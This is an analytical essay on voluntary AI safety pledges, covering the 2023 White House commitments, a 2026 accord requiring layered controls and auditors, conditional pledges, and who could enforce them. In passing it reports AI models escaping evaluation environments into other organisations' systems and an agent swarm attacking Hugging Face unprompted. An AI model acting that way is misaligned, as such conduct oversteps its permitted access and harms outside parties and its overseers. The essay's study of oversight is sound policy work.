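The second row shows a weakness in the drafting. The clause refers to regulations on the same "issues" but sets no minimum standard for them. For example, the companies promised to bring in independent experts to look for ways that a model could help someone build a weapon. A law that required only a short annual statement about testing would arguably cover the same issue, and the companies could then drop the stricter promise. A company that found its pledge expensive would have a reason to lobby for such a law.

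The clause is vague in other ways too. It does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that new state laws on safety reports have already ended part of its pledge. It also does not specify what happens when a law covers only some of the eight subjects. If Congress regulated testing but not the marking of AI-made images, a company might reasonably think that it was still committed to marking them, or that all its commitments had lapsed. And the companies only "intend" the promises to last, which leaves them free to change their minds.

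### What 16 companies told a reporter

Soon after the November 2024 election, the trade publication FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments under Trump. Its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports the replies, which fall into four groups.

| Reply | Companies |
|---|---|
| Explicit yes | Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI |
| General statement | Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Salesforce |
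| Declined to comment | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| No reply reported | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir, Stability AI |

Scale AI said most plainly that it intended to follow through on its commitments. Nvidia told FedScoop that its position had not changed, which counts as a yes. The general statements were friendly but made no specific commitments. OpenAI said it would work with the Trump administration as it had with Biden's, and pointed to posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed the importance of keeping America's lead in AI. IBM replied by arguing against burdensome rules, and gave mandatory third-party audits as an example.

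These answers are weak evidence about what the companies would do, because a company that planned to drop the pledge could have said yes to a reporter just as easily. Silence is also hard to interpret. In November 2024, a company might have kept every promise and still preferred not to praise Biden's policy in public, two months before it had to deal with the Trump administration.

The experts FedScoop interviewed expected the election to affect how open companies were more than how they behaved. Prem Trivedi, of the think tank New America, called the commitments broad and not "game-changing", and thought the new administration would put much less pressure on companies to explain how they trained their models. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of a professional association for privacy specialists, doubted that companies would stop investing in the areas the pledges covered, but Nicol Turner Lee of the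 Brookings Institution predicted that safety would lose priority.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed text about the 2023 White House commitments from the safety reporting section of its website. The technology site TechCrunch described the removal as quiet. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the pledges and that the site still described its work on them, and it promised to add a section showing where that work matched the pledges.

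If that explanation is accurate, the company deleted the text from a web page but kept its promise. The deletion still made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to the promise, at least for a few days. The White House had never appointed anyone to look for such changes, so it was left to a small campaign group to spot this one.

### Scores for 30 indicators

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check on the 2023 pledges. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The promise about model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has security practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

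The researchers searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave one point for each indicator if they found enough evidence and none if they did not. Two researchers scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs separately and agreed on 363 (about 76 percent). The whole team settled the rest. They attributed many of the disagreements to the wording of the commitments, since it is not obvious what would count as, say, "advancing privacy".

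In the published version, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average for that promise was 17 percent (8 of a possible 48 points).

A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing about what it did. Except for the promise to publish reports, the companies had never agreed to make their compliance public, and the researchers acknowledge that describing security measures in too much detail could weaken them. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-made sound and images was 92 percent, but half the companies got full marks because they made no models that produced either. The other eight averaged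 84 percent.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is unsurprising because they also advertise their models this way. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the rest. The researchers suspect that the companies that signed first were already closer to meeting the pledge.

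The companies' replies to FedScoop, which came from the same few weeks as the scores, were a poor guide to how the companies ranked. The three that said yes averaged 41 percent, while the two that declined to comment averaged 77 percent. Company size probably explains much of this gap, because a large developer has more staff to write safety reports and more lawyers to advise against answering reporters.

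The study's evidence ends on 31 December 2024, before Trump took office on 20 January 2025, so it cannot show whether the change of government altered what companies did.

A second reading taken today would not by itself show why the average had changed. Suppose it had fallen from 52 to 45. Companies might have stopped testing their models, or they might have kept testing but stopped publishing the results, as Trivedi expected. The fall might also be unrelated to the election, because competition between developers has intensified since 2024, which gives them a reason to release models faster and reveal less about them. To separate these causes, a researcher would need a comparison group, such as similar companies in countries where the government had not changed. If the average for those companies had fallen by 6 points over the same period, only 1 of the 7 points could be attributed to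 the American election.

It is also unclear how much the pledge itself changed, because nobody scored the companies in early 2023. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts look for dangers in GPT-4 before it released the model in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such things. The researchers who studied England's Responsibility Deal did try to judge which actions were new. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report this themselves within six months of making a commitment.

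Individual cases do not settle the matter either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Critics saw a broken promise and a sign of the new political climate, but OpenAI had left a longer gap while Biden was president, releasing GPT-4o in May 2024 and publishing its report that August.

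### The accord of September 2026

The second set of promises came from an administration that had shown little interest in the first. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord concerns AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for the technology.

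The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed safety incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from the environments where the company was evaluating them, then got into other organisations' systems without permission.

The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the new accord, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All three companies had signed the earlier pledges in 2023. Five of the 16 earlier signatories joined the new accord, and xAI signed for the first time.

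Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
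3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

As in banking and accounting, each of the four layers watches the one below it. If the monitoring software misses an attempted break-in, the internal team may notice that the software is faulty. If the team is too busy or too timid to complain, the auditor may find the fault, and the board committee can order the managers to repair it.

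However, the company controls every layer. It chooses and presumably pays its auditor, who reports to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could look for another the following year.

The accord also acknowledges that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but it commits the companies to them whether or not anyone requires it. This improves on the 2023 clause, because neither a weak law nor the absence of one would release a company from its promise. A new president could not end the promise either, because the text does not make it depend on who is president.

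But the accord lacks almost everything else that might make the sentence believable. It has no expiry date, so a company never has to renew the promise or openly refuse to. It sets no penalty for a company that ignores it and gives nobody the power to decide whether a company has done so. As signed, it also had no deadlines, so a company with no auditor a year later could have said that it was still looking for one.

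Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Its signatories disagreed about how far it went. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks, by contrast, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) adds that many developers already had internal safety teams. The second layer requires little extra effort from those developers, so any government could expect them to keep it.

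### Deadlines for auditors and boards

The accord got its first dates two months later, on 3 December 2026, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies. SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns. CNA (2026) reports the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Date | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed to" |
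| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The companies "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The companies "will aim to" |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no comparable test. On 1 January 2027 anyone can ask OpenAI or Meta to name its auditor, and a company that cannot do so will have missed a date the White House publicly announced.

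The order of the steps is less convincing. A company has to hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, though the auditor will presumably apply those standards. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. If a company finishes its standards on 30 January and its committee meets on the 31st, the directors can confirm that a document exists, but they will have no record of whether anyone followed it.

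Each company will also write its own standards. One might require staff to investigate every attempt by a model to reach the internet without permission, while another requires this only for attempts that succeed. Both could get a clean report from an honest auditor. The signatories promised to meet regularly and agree on common standards, which would reduce this problem, but none of the December dates applies to that promise.

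The wording is softest for the board committee. If a company's committee has not met by the end of January, the company can say that it aimed to hold the meeting. The committee is also the only layer above the company's managers, who may not be eager to speed it up.

### The two texts side by side

The accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments and demands more on those it does cover.

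| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | 16 companies by July 2024 | 6 companies, with the president's signature beside theirs |
| Models covered | New models more powerful than earlier ones | Frontier models, during training and deployment |
| Looking for dangers | Internal and outside testing for major public releases | Internal controls that monitor capabilities and behaviour |
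| Models that break into other systems | Tests of cyber abilities and the use of tools | Controls to ensure that it does not happen |
| Checks on the company's own work | Outside experts take part in testing | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Theft of model weights | Limits on access and detection of insider threats | Nothing specific |
| Outsiders who find flaws | Rewards for reporting them | Nothing |
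| Publication | A report for each significant new model | Nothing |
| AI-made sound and images | Marks or other ways to recognise them | Nothing |
| Bias, privacy and society's problems | Research and support | Nothing |
| Dealings with other companies | A forum to share information and standards | Regular meetings to set standards |
| When the promise ends | When regulations on the same issues come into force | No end stated |
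| Deadlines | None | None in the text; the first ones came in December |
| Penalty or enforcer | None | None |

The accord's focus on training fills a gap. The 2023 testing promise applied to major public releases, but Anthropic's models had broken into other systems while the company was still evaluating them. A developer could have kept that promise by testing a model before release and still have caused damage during the test.

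The loss of public reporting has the opposite effect. Under the 2023 text, readers could see in a company's report which dangers it had tested for. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board, and the company is not asked to publish them. If researchers repeated the 30-indicator study on the accord, they could probably find out whether a company had an auditor and a board committee, and they might give it full marks without knowing whether the auditor had found anything wrong.

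The stronger parts of each document could in theory bind the five companies that signed both, since nothing has happened that would end the 2023 promises. In practice, the 2023 text is now in an archive of the Biden White House's website, and the officials who met the companies in December asked about the new document.

Both texts call for cooperation among competitors, which carries some legal risk. Crowell & Moring warn that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. In this respect the accord looks more like the banks' climate alliance than the carmakers' agreements, which each company made separately with California. The present administration is unlikely to prosecute companies for attending meetings it asked for, but a later one might, and private plaintiffs can sue under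 any administration.

### A new Congress in 2027 and a new president in 2029

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, five weeks after the companies signed the accord. Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) reports that they took at least seven Senate seats from the Republicans, who had held a 53–47 majority. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) puts the Democrats at 55 Senate seats. By 22 November they had at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026).

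Candidates from both parties campaigned on worries about AI, including lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. The new members' terms begin on 3 January 2027, three days after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors, so a committee could start by asking whether they did.

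This gives the accord something close to an enforcer, though a temporary and unpredictable one. A congressional committee can make a company's executives explain under oath why it broke a voluntary pledge, and an executive who lies can go to prison, but the committee cannot fine the company for breaking the pledge. WilmerHale therefore advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these agree with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice is sensible for the companies, but it may also lead them to promise less or to use vaguer words.

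The accord could also become an embarrassment. WilmerHale thinks lawmakers may look into companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to a new White House ballroom. Democrats who see the accord as Trump's favour to the industry will have little interest in helping it succeed, and may prefer to show that it failed.

The alternative is a law such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that, according to Crowell & Moring, would require many of the same things as the accord, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. If it or a similar bill passed, the clause ending the 2023 pledges might finally take effect, at least for the subjects the law covered.

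Passing a law before 2029 would be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans to join them. Trump, who has resisted calls for new safety rules, could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, including at least 32 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including at least 12 Republicans. A law is more likely than it was in September, but it probably still depends on Trump changing his mind, perhaps after another serious incident.

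The president who obtained the accord will be in office for its first two years and nearly four months, compared with only eighteen months for the Biden commitments. The longer period gives the companies time to hire auditors, train staff and get used to reporting to a board committee while the officials who asked for these measures are still in office to follow up.

Those officials will leave soon afterwards, because the Constitution bars Trump from a third term and a new president will take office on 20 January 2029. The group that now follows up on the accord exists because Trump announced it, and his successor can close it or let it stop meeting. A Democrat might prefer a law to the accord, and a Republican might have campaigned on leaving the industry alone. Either could abandon the accord without revoking anything, by not asking the companies for their audit results.

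## Could conditional or staged pledges work for AI developers?

A developer can make a promise less dependent on officials' interest by tying it to conditions such as what its models can do or how its competitors behave. Some developers' safety policies included such promises before the accord.

| Condition | What the promise looks like | What a new government can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "If a model can do X, we do Y" | What it costs the company to do Y |
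| Competitors | "We may relax Y if a rival releases without it" | How careful the least careful rival is |
| Matching | "We do Y as long as you do" | Whether the other company keeps going |
| Enough signatures | "We do Y once five of us have signed" | Whether the companies risk prosecution, and who stays |
| Locked period | "We cannot stop doing Y before July" | Very little until July |

### What a model can do

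A capability trigger requires a company to act once one of its models gains a specified dangerous capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks, such as cyberattacks. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

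On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed two weeks later that it was. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing.

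The trigger therefore led to costly safeguards without any official having to invoke it. But in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI might have tightened its monitoring after that even without a written threshold.

Companies also write their own triggers and can change them. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but Constantin reports that it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, when Astra was already close to that level.

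Anthropic has had trouble deciding when AI is speeding up AI research enough to require stronger safeguards. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had replaced this with two tests. The first is whether models could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, and the second is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

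If AI tools keep progress at 10 units a year when it would otherwise have slowed to 4, they account for more than half of all progress. The second test is still not met, because total progress has not sped up. Anthropic defends this by saying that steady progress gives no strong sign of a coming acceleration, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to define. That may well be true, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a revised definition is better or just more convenient for the company. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July, and it promises only to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

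A trigger can also postpone a company's obligations until after an election. Suppose a company makes a promise in January 2027 that takes effect when its models reach a threshold, and there is a 30 percent chance each year that they will. There is a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) that they will not reach it by January 2029, in which case the company would not have to act on the promise while the government that welcomed it is in office. The next government might want the dangerous model for its own cyber operations, and might offer more for quick delivery than the company would lose by skipping the safeguards.

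OpenAI has added stages to its triggers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes moving a model from isolated research to use by employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. It cites GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI held back. In the staged bargains between companies and governments, each side could stop if the other cheated. Here OpenAI takes every step and decides whether it may take the next, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. A new government cannot easily disrupt this arrangement, but nobody outside the company can stop OpenAI from hurrying a review.

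### What competitors do

Anthropic used to make a much stronger promise, which applied whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this a commitment to pause.

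Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. It kept a list of safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Instead, it made three promises that depend on what its competitors do.

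| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or soon will have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
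| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which is when Anthropic would give up the most by pausing. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the company called that change mostly a clarification.

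The second promise is also hard to trigger. If Anthropic has five such competitors and each has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. Even if all five did, Anthropic would still need strong evidence of it.

OpenAI's clause works in the other direction, allowing it to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system in the same field without comparable ones. It must judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The duty to acknowledge a change is useful because weakening safeguards without saying so publicly would breach the policy. The risk condition offers less protection, since a company can always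 argue that a rival has already done most of the harm.

An election can trigger OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses even though neither company's clauses mention the government. Suppose both companies and a third, less careful developer have safeguards that score 9 out of 10. A new president rules out any AI law, and the third developer drops to 4. OpenAI may then go as low as 5, provided it judges that this adds little to the overall risk. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors lapses because they no longer all have strong safeguards. Both companies' promises are now looser, though the two might otherwise have ignored the election.

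A stricter successor government could have the opposite effect. If a new law forced the least careful developer back up to 9, OpenAI would lose its justification for relaxing its own safeguards, and Anthropic would again have to match the others or delay its own models. Competitor clauses therefore amplify the effect of government policy toward the least careful developer.

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such pledges by any developer worthless. If Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023. It also changed the policy before the situation it feared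 had arisen, so nobody found out whether it would have kept the original promise. Still, a modest promise can be worth more than an ambitious one if the company is more likely to keep it.

### Matching Anthropic's evaluators

Seven months later, Anthropic went first on a smaller matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers slow down enough for safety work to keep up. As a first step, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. The evaluators would have access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

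Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would adopt such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" without committing to anything. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man fully endorsed the plan.

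Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman's reported promise had no deadline, so it is hard to show that OpenAI is late.

The company that goes first can end up worse off. Suppose there are two companies, and a company that admits evaluators loses 3 a year because its releases are slower. Each company that admits them also increases public trust in the industry, which is worth 2 a year to each of the two companies. A company that admits evaluators alone therefore loses 1 a year overall.

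| | OpenAI admits evaluators | OpenAI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits evaluators | Each gains 1 | Anthropic loses 1, OpenAI gains 2 |
| Anthropic does not | Anthropic gains 2, OpenAI loses 1 | Neither gains |

Once Anthropic has committed itself unconditionally, OpenAI gains 2 by doing nothing and only 1 by following. If Anthropic had instead promised to admit evaluators only while OpenAI did the same, OpenAI would gain 1 by following and 0 by doing nothing, so it would follow. But such a promise lets either company end the arrangement for both. If a new government persuaded OpenAI to stop admitting evaluators, Anthropic could stop too.

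Amodei believes other pressures make up the difference. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the example, recruits and customers would have to be worth more than 1 a year to OpenAI. No government controls that benefit, though Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it is large.

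Matching also brings companies up only to the leader's standard. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even Anthropic's standard badly inadequate, and objects that a company which races to stay ahead so that others will copy its safety practices makes them race too. Amodei acknowledges this racing problem. His November essay proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. Such a law would bind OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but it depends on politicians to pass it, and voluntary matching was supposed to reduce that dependence.

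### Waiting for enough signatures

Groups of more than two companies can use an assurance contract, in which no company has to act until enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined.

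Suppose a safeguard costs each of six developers 10 a year and gives each of them a benefit of 3 for every developer that adopts it. A company that adopts it alone loses 7, but if all six adopt it, each gains 8. A contract that starts only when all six have signed makes signing safe, because no company has to adopt the safeguard alone. It also prevents free riding, since the contract never starts if a company refuses, but this means any one company can block it.

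A contract that needs only four signatures can take effect even if one company refuses to sign, but it encourages others to hold back. If four companies sign, each gains 2, while the two that don't sign gain 12 each without contributing anything, so every company would prefer to be one of those two.

An election makes the choice harder. Suppose the contract lapses if membership falls below the number it needed to start, and each of the six companies has a 90 percent chance of staying under the next government. If the companies decide independently, a contract that needs all six has a 53 percent chance of surviving, and one that needs four has a 98 percent chance. The 98 percent is too optimistic because the companies' decisions would be related. The six American banks left the climate alliance within about a month of each other in reaction to the same election.

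The accord is simpler than an assurance contract because each signatory's promise applies whether or not the others keep theirs. This makes the accord more likely to survive if one company leaves, but it offers no reassurance to a company that fears being the only one to comply.

### When cooperation looks like a cartel

An assurance contract among AI developers would be an agreement among competitors, which is suspect under American antitrust law. Companies can usually share methods for testing models without much trouble. But if they agree to delay new models, they are agreeing to offer customers less than they could. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* links to accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have been slowing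 AI progress to control the market.

A friendly government can decline to prosecute, but that does not make an agreement legal. In the 1930s American oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it.

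The carmakers' 1955 agreement to share emissions patents also ended in an antitrust case. In January 1969, days before Lyndon Johnson left office, the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. Richard Nixon's administration settled the case later that year without a trial. A hostile prosecutor could describe an agreement to slow AI for safety in much the same words, even though its purpose is better.

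The antitrust risk also outlasts the government that tolerated the agreement. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for damages, and prosecutors have five to bring criminal charges. A meeting in December 2026 could therefore lead to a lawsuit in late 2030, nearly two years into the next presidency.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intends to challenge their plans on antitrust grounds, but the department can later change its position. The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, which members can use as a defence in antitrust cases. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Such an agreement can last five years, so one made in 2027 could outlast the present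 administration. The next administration could still end it early, and a court might doubt that slowing commercial AI counts as national defence.

The developers could avoid much of this risk if each made its own promise, as the carmakers did with California. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants companies to set standards together while they wait for laws. Shared standards for evidence are easier to defend than shared limits on speed, and each company can adopt them without promising its rivals anything.

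### A rule the owner cannot switch off

A company could also give up the ability to break its promise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would check everything going in and out. The processor could confirm facts about the chip's work to outsiders without revealing the details. It could also block work that broke a rule, such as a limit on the computing used to train one model. Forcing the case open would erase the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable it.

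The owner of AI chips could lock a rule onto them for a fixed time, during which even the owner could not remove it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants also promise to renew well before the lock expires. Suppose two companies lock a training limit for one year on 1 July 2028 and agree to renew it by 1 January 2029. If one company misses that deadline, the other has six months' warning while both are still bound. A president who took office on 20 January and wanted faster training could not get either company to unlock its chips before July.

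One company's promise to lock its chips only if another did would be hard to enforce through the chips themselves. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the companies take turns locking some of their chips at a time. This applies Schelling's method of giving $1,000 at a time to chips.

A lock covers only the chips that have it, so a company could train a forbidden model on older ones. A lock can also enforce only rules that a machine can check. A processor can count calculations but cannot check whether an auditor is independent, so a lock could not enforce the accord's main promises. Under one option in the proposal, chips would stop working unless they received a software update every few months. If a government agency had to approve those updates, the next government would inherit that power along with the agency.

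The system was still a research proposal in 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Chipmakers already sell some of the parts, including hardware that encrypts data during processing. For international use, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also calls for a design that rival countries trust, supervision of the factories and a register of AI chips. It suggests thoroughly testing about one finished device in 1,000. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. Governments would probably need years to arrange all this, so no company can count on the system before January 2029.

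### The audit promise, rewritten

The accord's promise to have an outside auditor needs no new technology. A company could rewrite it, on its own and without waiting for the others, along these lines:

1. **Term.** An independent auditor will examine the company's safety controls every year from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2030.
2. **Stages.** The company will name the auditor and publish the standards to be applied by 31 January 2027. The auditor will publish a conclusion on each control every 30 September. By 30 September 2028 the company will sign and pay for the remaining audits, and by 31 March 2030 it will announce whether it will renew the promise.
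3. **Notice.** The company will give 180 days' public notice, with reasons, before it withdraws or weakens any term, unless the law requires it to act sooner.
4. **Exit.** The company may withdraw only if a law or court order forbids the audit, or if a new law requires one that the auditor considers at least as demanding. In either case, only the affected part of the promise ends. An election, an official's request or a rival's conduct is not a ground for withdrawal.

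The next president will take office with almost two years left on this promise. That president might want the audits to stop, be indifferent to them, or want more than the company promised.

| Term | Hostile successor | Indifferent successor | Stricter successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | Has nothing to revoke, but can punish companies that comply | Cannot end the promise by neglect | Has nearly two years to replace it with a law |
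| Dated stages | Cannot undo two published audits, but knows when the next is due | Need not ask, because anyone can see a missed date | Can copy the dates and standards into a law |
| Public notice | Gets its way after 180 days if the company gives in | Makes a quiet exit difficult | Learns early that a company wants to leave |
| Limited exit | Can create a ground by banning the audit | Gives the company no excuse | Must pass a law at least as demanding to replace the promise |

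The rewritten promise works best when few people would otherwise notice the company breaking it. Suppose an audit costs the company 10 a year, mostly because its findings delay releases. If the company could stop quietly, it would lose only 3 a year in trust, so it would stop. If it had to publish a conclusion every September, people would notice a missing one. Announcing that it was leaving without any of the grounds it had listed might lose it 12 a year, so it would do better to continue.

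A hostile successor government can change that result. If it offered contracts worth 8 a year to companies that dropped their auditors, the company would gain 18 by leaving and lose 12. The 180 days' notice would then only delay its exit. If the banks' climate alliance had required such notice, Goldman Sachs would have stayed until June 2025 instead of leaving in December 2024. Customers and other governments would have had time to object, but the bank would also have been exposed to hostile attorneys general for six more months. Some companies would refuse to sign for that reason.

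A hostile government could also forbid the audit outright, perhaps by claiming that giving outsiders access to an AI company threatens national security. The exit clause limits the damage. For example, if an order barred auditors from seeing model weights, they could still check whether the company had investigated its models' attempts to break into other systems.

If the company pays for the later audits five weeks before the November 2028 election, it has less reason to cancel them afterwards, because cancelling would save little money. But the fee is only a small part of the cost. Most of the cost comes from acting on the findings, and the company cannot pay for that in advance.

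If the next government is stricter, a company could use a weak law as an excuse to drop a stronger promise, as the 2023 pledge arguably allows. Under the new wording, a law that required audits of cybersecurity controls but not biological ones would replace only the cybersecurity part of the pledge. The auditor would decide whether the law was demanding enough, which is better than letting the company decide, though the company still pays the auditor.

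Companies may also object that the exit clause ignores competition from rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for giving up its promise to pause. But an audit costs much less than a pause, and a company can keep training its next model while it is being audited. The company would have more reason to worry about the last audit, in September 2030, because by then it might have no further audits to protect. The March renewal deadline is meant to reduce this problem by making a company that declines to renew say so six months before that audit, while it is still bound by the promise and its customers still have time to ask why.

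## Who could enforce an AI safety pledge after the government changes?

A developer that promises an annual audit can skip it with little consequence if nobody can punish the developer. The White House cannot punish developers for breaking the pledges it obtained, but courts, regulators and business partners have some power to do so. Each can act only on certain kinds of promise, and an election can weaken several of these enforcers.

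| Enforcer | What it can compel | Evidence it needs | What a presidential election can do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | An end to a deceptive claim, with fines if the company repeats it | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | Change its leaders and priorities |
| State attorneys general | Penalties under consumer law and state AI laws | A misleading claim, a missed report or a broken safety plan | Nothing directly, but a new president and Congress can override state AI laws |
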